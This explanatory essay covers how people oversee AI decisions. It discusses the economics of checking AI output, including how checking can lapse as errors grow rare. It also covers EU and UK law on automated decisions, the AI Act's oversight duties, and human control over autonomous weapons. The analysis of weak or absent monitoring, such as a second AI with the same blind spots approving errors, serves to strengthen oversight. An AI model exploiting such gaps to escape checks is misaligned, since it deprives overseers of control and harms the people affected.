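*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds similar jumps in a fuller model, where workers choose whether to hand a task to AI and how carefully to verify the result. Two workers whose ability to spot errors differs only slightly may behave quite differently, with one verifying the AI's work and the other accepting it without checking, even though neither is lazy or biased. The gain from checking is smaller than under the simple rule, because a worker who finds an error has to redo the task and may get it wrong.

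The worker and the employer may also lose different amounts from the same error. Suppose a missed error costs the lender 200, but the officer receives only a reprimand, which she would pay 60 to avoid. At a 3% error rate, her own gain from checking is 0.9, which is less than the effort of 2, so she doesn't check, although the lender would want her to.

A bonus for each correct result could close this gap, but it would have to grow as the system improves. If the bonus were the officer's only reason to check, it would have to be about 133 when the system is wrong in 3% of cases, 400 at 1% and 4,000 at 0.1%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a version of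 this problem that Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the "human-AI contracting paradox". Employers can partly avoid the problem by planting errors and paying people for catching them, however rare real errors are.

Some evidence suggests that people follow the rule at least roughly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which participants engaged more with an AI's output when verifying it took less effort or when the cost of a mistake was more salient. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer in 120 reviews of AI-written drafts and told it the true error rate each time. Tripling the error rate led the reviewer to make about 2.4 more lookups, while nine lookups were enough to check every line. This test covered one model on one task and isn't direct evidence about people.

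A lender can also put the wrong error rate into the rule. If the system makes errors in 3% of cases and reviewers catch half of them, only 1.5% of finished cases contain an error. A manager who looks at finished cases will calculate a gain of 0.015 × 0.5 × 200 = 1.5 and stop the checking because it costs 2. The error rate in finished cases will then double. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls this effect "masking" and argues that a system's authority should depend on its accuracy before anyone corrects it. In one of the paper's examples, a system that is right 67% of the time appears to be right 90% of the time because reviewers fix 70% of its mistakes.

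### When reviewers' time is fixed

So far the lender could buy another check whenever one was worth more than 2. In practice it may have one qualified officer with time for 100 checks a day. If 400 cases a day each justify a check, 300 won't get one. Checking one case also leaves her less time to catch errors in others, so she should start with the cases where a minute of her attention saves the most.

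*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) derives a rule for reviewing AI drafts that wait in a queue. A reviewer should check a draft only if its risk of error exceeds θ/(κK), where θ is the loss from keeping other work waiting, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the loss from a missed error. In the paper's example, this threshold rises from 10.6% to 32.9% when risky drafts become more common, so a draft with a 30% chance of error that would normally be checked no longer is. Drafts that still qualify get less time than equally risky drafts did before. A reviewer would behave this way even without automation bias. The model applies to a reviewer who can judge a draft's risk at a glance, and one who can't would also miss some of the worst drafts.

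Skipping checks may not save time for long, since the same team can end up correcting the errors it missed. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour of review, plus a long correction in the 15% of cases where the review misses an error. The average with AI is 0.85 hours, but each long correction delays the tasks queued behind it. Waiting times are longer with AI unless doing all the work by hand would fill at least 76% of the team's time.

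Harmful decisions can increase even when accuracy improves, if the number of cases grows faster. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency where AI-assisted development triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate. If the agency once made 20 harmful approvals among 1,000 applications, it would now make 30 among 3,000, and even highly motivated reviewers would have no more hours than before.

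An organisation can estimate in advance whether it has enough reviewers. Azevedo's formula for the smallest share of outputs they must check is

(target accuracy − AI accuracy) ÷ (share of outputs the AI gets wrong × share of errors reviewers fix).

If the AI is right 55% of the time, reviewers fix 65% of the errors in what they check, and the target is 80% accuracy, the reviewers have to check at least 85% of the outputs. A team with time to check only half should either accept a lower target or give the AI less to do.

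### The cost of verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. For each task they compare the cost of automating it with the cost of having a person verify the result. More computing power and knowledge lower the cost of automation. The cost of verification is

wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ experience of the person checking.

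Time matters because whoever approves the work remains responsible for it until any mistake is discovered. A programmer finds out almost immediately that code won't compile, while an investor may wait years to learn that a start-up was a bad investment. Experienced people can often see a problem sooner, but they cost more. If an expert has twice the experience of a colleague and earns three times as much, having the expert verify the work costs 50% more.

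When AI is cheaper than a worker but verifying its work costs more than a firm will pay, the firm can profit by using the work unverified. Catalini and colleagues call this the "runaway risk zone" and expect it to grow because computing power can expand much faster than human experience, and automation may reduce that experience by taking over the routine work through which junior staff learn. They conclude that people can't keep checking everything as the volume of AI work rises, so they will inevitably have to ration their checks and rely on samples.

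A firm could cut the measured cost of checking by having a second AI do it. But if both systems have the same blind spots, the checker will approve mistakes it should catch. The firm would then record more verified work while its actual control weakened.

The argument is plausible, but its equations illustrate it without testing it against data. It relies heavily on the assumption that verification will continue to require human time, although Catalini and colleagues accept that some domains, such as mathematical proofs, allow "easy verification". Their prediction is more convincing for work such as corporate strategy, where a bad decision can look good for years.

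### Losses that fall on other people

A lender that wrongly refuses a good applicant loses some interest, but the applicant may lose a house. Suppose the total loss is 200 and the lender bears only 50 of it. At a 3% error rate, the lender gains 0.75 from a check, well below the cost of 2, although the total gain to everyone is 3. The lender will leave such cases unchecked even if it has plenty of reviewers and estimates the error rate correctly. Checking would pay only if the lender bore at least 133 of the loss.

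Catalini and colleagues find that the effort firms put into verification approaches zero as their share of the harm does. They recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would make firms pay for more of the harm and so lead them to spend more on verification.

Liability leads to more checking only if it falls on someone who can change how much checking happens. Users of AI agents risk becoming "liability sponges", according to Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), because organisations rely on them for safety without giving them the authority or resources to supervise. If a loan officer has 400 cases and time to check 100, heavier penalties on the officer won't get the other 300 checked. Penalties on the lender might, since it can hire another officer or accept fewer applications.

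Aghion and Tirole mention that some legal specialists think a parent company or director should bear more liability when overseeing fewer activities, because closer supervision brings more real control. That seems fair to an overstretched individual, but it would let a company that uses AI reduce its liability by assigning each reviewer more systems than they can watch.

Some harm is spread across so many firms that no single firm has much reason to prevent it. In Pinter's model, diverted AI capacity raises the risk of a loss that hits the whole economy, and each firm treats that risk as beyond its control. Pinter finds that people can gain if firms together move a little spending from AI capacity to verification. Simply making every firm verify more doesn't necessarily leave people better off, because it pushes up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and weakens the AI agents'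 incentive to do it.

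## What the law lets AI decide without a person

A lender that bears only part of the harm from a wrong refusal has too little reason to check its refusals. Data protection law partly makes up for this by limiting which decisions the lender may leave to a system and often giving applicants a right to have a person review the decision. In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea of such limits to a 1978 French law that stopped courts from relying solely on automated processing when assessing someone's behaviour.

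To determine whether an AI system may make a decision alone, a lawyer asks whether the decision is solely automated, whether it significantly affects the person concerned, whether an exception allows it, and which safeguards the organisation must then provide.

### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing". Under guidelines the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, human involvement has to be meaningful for a decision to fall outside the article. A lender therefore can't avoid it with a token review, such as having a clerk click "approve" on every file.

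In the earlier example, the lender reserves 400 of its 1,000 applications for staff, who are overloaded and approve 380 of them without reading them. Under the lender's policy, 600 decisions are automated, but on the authorities' reading 980 are. Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends on the authority a system exercises in practice, whatever the organisation's rules say.

The decision must also have a legal effect or a "similarly significant" one. A legal effect changes someone's rights, as when an agency refuses a benefit or a company cancels a contract. The GDPR's examples of decisions with similarly significant effects are automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting without any human intervention. The rule does not cover most targeted advertising.

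Losing access to work also qualifies. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over software that suspended drivers when it detected suspected fraud or when their customer ratings fell too low. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that drivers with persistently low ratings lost their accounts permanently, with no person involved in the decision. The case began with a complaint from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed. According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), the company said that it dropped the fraud process in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022, and that people now review suspensions.

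### When a score is itself the decision

Many decisions involve two organisations. For example, a credit agency calculates a score and a bank uses it, so each can say that the other decided. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that the agency's score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In that case, the bank refused a loan almost every time the score was poor.

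The court worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, the applicant could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The agency, which does know, would have owed no explanation under the rules on automated decisions.

Under the ruling, the duties of companies that sell scores depend on how their customers use them. If one bank refuses everyone below 600 points and another treats the score as one factor among ten, the score is an automated decision at the first bank but probably not at the second. The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and the agency may be unable to see how much weight each bank gives its score. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells rankings of job applicants to employers who interview only the top ten.

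### Exceptions and safeguards

The exceptions to Article 22 let an organisation leave a significant decision to a system if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The system may use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

The contract exception is the most disputed, because "necessary" can be read strictly or loosely. Read strictly, the exception would rarely cover ordinary loans, because a lender whose staff could decide an application doesn't need a system to do it. On the looser reading, the exception applies because the lender has to make a decision, by whatever means, before it can sign the contract.

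The 2017 guidelines lean towards the strict reading but accept that a large volume of cases can justify automated decisions. They give the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and has no practical way to draw up a shortlist without software. By that logic, AI tools that make it easy to apply for hundreds of jobs could widen what an employer's own AI may lawfully decide, because the exception covers more cases as applications increase.

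An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. People can only contest decisions they know about, so the GDPR also requires organisations to disclose automated decisions and give "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that this means explaining the procedure and principles the organisation actually applied. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must put its claim to a regulator or court rather than simply refuse to answer. Three months later, Rijo reports, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

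### Britain's move from prohibition to permission

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed the rule on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the British version with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". When judging whether human involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. Article 22B restricts decisions that use sensitive data. It also bars automated decisions where the organisation relies on a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes for which it need not weigh its own interests against the person's. Any other significant decision may be fully automated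 if the organisation provides the safeguards in Article 22C.

| | EU (Article 22) | UK (Articles 22A to 22D) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibition with three exceptions | Permission with safeguards |
| Ordinary personal data | Needs a contract, a law or explicit consent | Can rest on the organisation's legitimate interests |
| Sensitive data | Needs explicit consent or substantial public interest | Needs explicit consent, or substantial public interest together with a contract or law |
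| Usual safeguards | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention, a right to contest | The same |
| Who settles what "meaningful" involvement is | Courts, with guidance from regulators | Courts, with guidance from the regulator, unless ministers make regulations |

The safeguards are nearly identical, so the reform mainly changes what an organisation must show before it automates. The law firm Mills & Reeve, in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), says that Uber's old process would not necessarily have been legal in Britain either. The Dutch authority found that Uber had not properly told drivers that software was making the decisions, which would also breach Article 22C.

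The last row of the table could matter most. Under Article 22D, a minister can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that a described type of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to stop companies from counting a quick click as meaningful human involvement, or to allow this.

For now, the best guide is *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, updated on 31 March 2026. The ICO expects a reviewer to understand the system's logic and limitations, consider the data behind the result, examine the decision while it can still change, and have the authority to change it. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as review.

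The reviewer has to do this for every decision, because a decision that nobody checked had no human involvement. If a lender's staff properly review 60 of 600 cases, the other 540 are still automated, and those applicants are owed the safeguards. This doesn't prohibit sampling, which some economists think is unavoidable as AI takes on more work, but a lender that samples can't describe the whole process as human.

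Two of the ICO's examples show how it distinguishes human decisions from automated ones. A personnel manager who reviews clocking-in records and then warns an employee about lateness has made a human decision, even though a machine collected the data. A bank makes an automated decision when its system raises a customer's credit limit and a person reviews the case only if the customer complains. That review is a safeguard, but the decision still counts as automated because it was made before anyone looked at the case.

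The ICO also says that a system which only applies a simple rule may not be making a decision. If a shop has chosen which payment cards to accept, the shop made the decision and the till applies it. This seems right for payment cards but is harder to apply to loans. If a lender sets a minimum income and a computer rejects everyone below it, a person chose the rule, but nobody considered the individual applicants, who are no better off than if a complicated model had refused them.

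The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision therefore falls outside the rule if an officer has that opportunity, even if the officer never uses it. For lenders, the test depends on what reviewers actually do. The police fall in between. They are subject to the "meaningful" test, but they can withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided someone properly reconsiders the decision as soon as is practicable.

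One reasonable argument for permitting automated decisions is that a ban with narrow exceptions gives organisations a reason to keep human reviewers for show, since a decision that appears to be made by a person escapes the ban. If automation is legal, a lender has less reason to pretend and can tell applicants that a system decided.

The drawback is that the applicant has to start the review. Suppose a system refuses 200 people and 20 of those refusals are wrong. If one in ten of the people refused asks for a review, and those wrongly refused are no more likely to ask than the others, a person looks at only about two of the 20 mistakes. Under compulsory review, all 20 would go to a person. Which arrangement protects people better depends on whether compulsory reviewers would read the files, an empirical question that neither law settles.

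### The EU's attempt to loosen Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of two amending laws, one on AI and the other mostly on data. The second would change Article 22 of the GDPR to state when automated decisions are allowed, and would adopt the looser meaning of "necessary". Under the Commission's wording, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could also make it.

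The Council, where member state governments negotiate, deleted this from its first draft in February 2026. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of more than 50 civil society organisations, welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's presidency then restored a milder version in April. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note on the April draft, Article 22 would remain a prohibition, with its three exceptions unchanged. The looser meaning of "necessary" moved into a recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles of an EU law.

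Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which criticises the Council for delivering too little reform, notes that recitals can influence how courts read a law but don't bind like its articles. Even as a recital, the April wording would help a lender a good deal. At present an applicant can argue that the system wasn't necessary because the bank had staff who could have decided the loan. The recital would give the bank a ready answer to that argument.

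The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Summaries by the Society for Computers & Law (*EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*) and the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin (*Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe*, 2026) list many changes to the GDPR but mention none to automated decisions. The April wording may have survived and seemed too minor to report, or it may have been dropped. Neither summary suggests that the Council wants to lift the prohibition.

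The European Parliament has not yet taken a position but should do so in February 2027. In June, a joint draft report from two of its committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). That draft may change, since members have tabled many amendments. The privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 of those on the GDPR and online privacy for its *Ranking*. Once Parliament has a position, it and the Council will have to agree on one text. The current Article 22 applies until they do.

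### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR protects people from certain automated decisions, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems. The Act's strictest requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants, grade students or help decide asylum claims.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers, the companies that develop a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The person overseeing it must be able to understand its abilities and limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 14 also explicitly requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting.

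Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

Neither Article 14 of the AI Act nor Article 22 of the GDPR generally requires a person to approve each decision. The main exception is software that identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the Act allows some exemptions for policing and border control. For most other systems, it can be enough under Article 14 for a person to monitor the system and intervene when necessary. A lender might therefore comply with Article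 14 by having someone supervise a system that decides loans by itself, but still break Article 22 if none of its exceptions covers those decisions.

Splitting the duties between two companies also leaves a gap. A provider can meet its duties by supplying a clear display, good training material and a stop button, and the lender can then assign 400 files a day to one officer. The lender has arguably failed to meet its own duties, because an officer without enough time lacks the necessary "support". But the Act sets no limit on cases per reviewer, so a regulator would have to argue the point each time.

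These duties don't apply yet. For systems in listed areas such as employment and education, they were due to start on 2 August 2026. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. Negotiators reached a deal on the law on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June.

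### Agents that sign contracts

Someone who wants an AI agent to shop for them wants to give the system authority, unlike a refused borrower. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act with rules for this. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), consumers using such an agent for the first time would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (those above a certain price, for example), or none. They could change their choice at any time.

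The consumer couldn't delegate every decision to the agent. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation. Requiring a person here makes sense because consumers can't allow for a provider's hidden interest when they choose a setting. But confirmation protects only people who read the disclosure, and a shopper who sees one on every purchase may soon stop reading. The proposal excludes financial services from these rules, so they wouldn't cover an agent that arranges loans.

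### Why lawmakers changed the rules

The main official reason for the data omnibus is economic. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the aim as strengthening competitiveness and reducing the regulatory burden. For Article 22, the Commission gave legal certainty as its reason. The British government also promoted its Act as a way to help the economy and improve public services. It is hard to find supporters arguing that AI systems now decide well enough to need less supervision, or laws that make permission depend on how well a system performs, which suggests that better AI is not the main reason for these reforms.

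Articles 22A to 22D of the British law contain no accuracy threshold, so a ten-year-old scoring program gets the same permission as the latest model. In these reforms, lawmakers didn't extend AI's authority based on tests of what it can do. AI research may still have played a role, since AI's usefulness may be part of why governments worry about competitiveness.

Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that the AI Act was delayed because technical standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready, and companies would have had to comply without knowing what compliance involved. The wider package also aimed to improve competitiveness, according to *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax.

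Missing standards explain the delay to Article 14 better than the delay to Article 26. A provider needs to know what counts as effective oversight before designing for it. A hospital needs the provider's instructions, but it doesn't need a technical standard to give a trained person the authority and time to overrule a system. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once it confirmed that the supporting measures were available, with fixed dates only as a backstop. Parliament's negotiators preferred certainty, so the duties will now begin on fixed dates whether or not the standards are finished.

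Companies and civil society groups disagree about whether the law was the problem. Industry groups say that complicated digital rules hold back European firms. *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), a joint appeal signed by more than 30 associations and published by FEDMA in June 2026, urged the Council not to sacrifice competitiveness for a quick deal. Days later, a group of governments led by Germany won more time, which the Czech association AAVIT welcomed in *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The business case for changing Article 22 is more specific. A bank that can't tell whether a court will accept its system as "necessary" may keep staff on routine approvals only to reduce its legal risk, and those staff may add little if they rarely change the outcome.

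EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards. In an interview with the French site Clubic, *On a l'impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent les règles*, EDRi policy adviser Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal argues that the Commission never showed that the problems come from the legislation rather than from a failure to apply it. Some members of Parliament share her suspicion about whose interests the reform serves. heise online's *Digital "Omnibus"* reports that Michael McNamara found it astonishing that the Commission's drafts reproduced proposals from large technology companies "article by article". Yet McNamara also co-wrote the parliamentary report that accepted the AI Act's delay because the standards were late, according to the European Outdoor Group, a trade body. He apparently thinks that part of the package addresses a practical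 problem, even though he sees lobbying behind the rest.

The Uber case gives EDRi's argument some support. The existing Article 22 was clear enough for a regulator to impose the second-largest fine in the GDPR's history, but the fine came about four years after Uber says it had stopped the last of the practices. Faster enforcement would have helped a driver who lost an account in 2021 more than a clearer definition. The case is weaker evidence about banks, because they dispute what "necessary" means for a contract, and faster enforcement wouldn't clarify that.

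## Meaningful human control over weapons

One test in data protection law is whether a person was meaningfully involved in a decision, such as whether to grant a loan. Campaigners had already proposed a similar standard for weapons, where a right to contest the decision afterwards would not help anyone the weapon had killed.

### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British minister promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British campaign group Article 36 pointed out that this ruled out little. The Ministry of Defence's doctrine described a drone that looks for targets and reports them to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The ministry thought it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensors, and that this could be legal. Somebody always sets at least some limits on a weapon's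 mission, so a government could describe almost any weapon as under human control.

Article 36 therefore asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with three minimum requirements. The operator and planners need enough information about the target area, why the system suggested a target and what the weapon will do there. A person must start the attack with a deliberate act. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. A single attack can include several targets, but control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need fresh thought. In a later briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control had to involve more than pressing a button when prompted by a computer.

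In June 2013 another minister told Parliament that a limited number of defensive weapon systems could already run in automatic mode, but that a person always set the parameters, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013). Article 36 gave the example of anti-missile guns on ships. The usual argument that such weapons are legal is that the operator knows what the sensors respond to and controls where and for how long the weapon is switched on.

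The phrase soon entered the UN talks on autonomous weapons, often without the words "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people then interpreted it in several ways. It could mean control over a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. These are quite different, since an admiral who approves the purchase of a missile system has some control over the system but none over a particular launch.

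### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to work out what "meaningful human control" should mean. They argue that being "in the loop" isn't enough, because a person may have too little information to influence the outcome or may not understand what the system can do. They start from a theory of moral responsibility by philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone on a powerful drug, for example, causes their own actions but may be unable to respond to a good reason to stop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to people and machines acting together, which gives them two conditions for meaningful human control.

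The first condition, *tracking*, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The system must give the right answer, and that answer must be one that would have changed if the facts had been different, an idea taken from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. The paper's example is an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on its photographs, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon could similarly hit only lawful targets for months by relying on a feature those targets happened to share.

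The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The decision they are responsible for may come long before the harm. A drunk driver who can no longer control the car is still responsible for choosing to drink. A pilot who can't override a collision-avoidance system may be responsible for not checking it before the flight, but if the pilot had no way to discover the problem, the designers may be responsible instead.

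Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. The reasons a system tracks can be those of its designers or of legislators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that high autonomy can and should be combined with human control. They also accept that a system under meaningful human control can serve a terrible purpose if the people behind it want it to.

### Ten seconds to veto a strike

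Suppose a warship's missile defence detects an object 10 kilometres away, approaching at 250 metres per second. It will arrive in 40 seconds. The software takes 10 seconds to classify it, and the ship has to fire at least 20 seconds before impact. That leaves the operator 10 seconds to veto the launch before the ship fires automatically.

The captain's reason for firing is that the object is attacking the ship. But suppose the software classifies objects only by speed and heading, so it would also label an airliner on the same course as hostile. The veto helps only if the operator can tell an attacker from an airliner. If the screen shows only the word "hostile" and a countdown, the operator will probably respond the same way to both. The person and the software together then fail the tracking condition, even though the veto works. More time with the same screen wouldn't help, but a trained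 operator who could also see the airliner's identification signal might need only a few seconds.

The ship can fail the tracing condition as well. The operator has learned when to press the button but not how the software classifies objects. The captain turned on automatic mode believing the operator would catch mistakes. The engineers tested the software for the open ocean and didn't know the ship would patrol under an air route. Each understands part of the system, but nobody understands enough to answer for what it does on that patrol. After a mistaken strike, the operator would be the easiest person to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that blaming people who lacked the relevant control is unfair and may not hold up in court.

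The table compares this ship with two others. The second has the same software and screen, but the operator has to press a button to fire. On the third, nobody can veto a launch, but the captain switches automatic mode off near air routes, and the system never fires at an object that sends a civilian identification signal. The captain has also studied the test results and accepted responsibility for using the system.

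| Arrangement | A person starts each attack | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-second veto, uninformative screen | No | Fails | Fails |
| Button needed to fire, same screen | Yes | Fails | Fails |
| No veto, but strict limits that the captain understands | No, only switches the system on | Can pass | Can pass |

The third ship probably protects airliners best, yet it gives the operator the least to do. Some scholars would still reject it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite writers who insist that a person must decide close to the time of every attack, and another who thinks careful planning under NATO's targeting procedures can be enough. The disagreement matters for missile defence because a rule that requires a considered decision each time might leave the crew undefended.

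Planted cases can show whether a lender's staff read their files, and they could also test for tracking. A navy could play recordings of airliners to the crew in a simulator and count how often the ship would have fired. Tracing requires a different test, such as asking the captain before deployment which objects the software can't tell apart.

### What the American directive requires

The United States sets its requirement in different wording. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, people who authorise or operate these weapons must also use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The weapons must have performed reliably under realistic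 conditions, and testing for this might have exposed the airliner problem before the ship sailed. Senior officials must also review some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use.

The 2023 revision mainly made the review process easier to follow, adding a flowchart and a working group to run the process. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision placed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, and DoD ManTech reported that a Pentagon official described it as "a clarification, not a major change".

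The directive lets the Pentagon and its commanders decide what level of judgement is appropriate. A person might have to approve each target in a drone strike, but only decide when to switch on a ship's missile defence. The requirement also concerns what a weapon's design allows, so a weapon that lets its operator use judgement can meet it even if the operator never does, although the separate duty of care might then apply.

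Congress tightened the reporting rules slightly in the defence act for fiscal 2026. The Pentagon must now notify congressional defence committees within 30 days of waiving the directive's requirements, and give its reasons, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

Military doctrine moved in the other direction. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting guidance without announcing the change, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the document, the Pentagon describes current practice as human in the loop and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop instead. It attributes this shift to the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI, which it says may also make completely autonomous systems necessary. It acknowledges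 serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

On 5 June, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action when needed. Having a person on the loop could satisfy that definition.

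The memorandum gives the rapid development of AI capabilities as the reason for the annual review. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision schedule before. The annual review ties the rules on human control to progress in AI much more directly than the British and EU changes to data protection law do. However, a review could also tighten the rules, and the argument about adversaries in the targeting doctrine suggests that competition is at least as important a cause as research.

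Monitoring can replace human approval only if somebody does it. In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on four said their project's requirements didn't match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which come from a 2021 memo rather than Directive 3000.09. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects is a small sample and some were at an early stage, but the answers are a poor sign for a doctrine that would rely on monitoring instead of approval.

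Some senators want to put human control into law, where the Pentagon couldn't change it alone. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the fiscal 2027 defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law, but it doesn't spell out what human judgement involves. The House passed its own version in July. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in protest over the war with Iran, and that it had not advanced by October.

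### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While Congress debated the rules, the AI developer Anthropic tried to set its own limits by contract. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. That September, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to its court petition as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The Pentagon refused to accept those two restrictions.

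The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon made "any lawful use" its policy for all AI suppliers. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. His department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

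On 27 August a federal district court in California struck down one of them. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the court found that a company openly enforcing the terms of its contract didn't fit that definition, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judge also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

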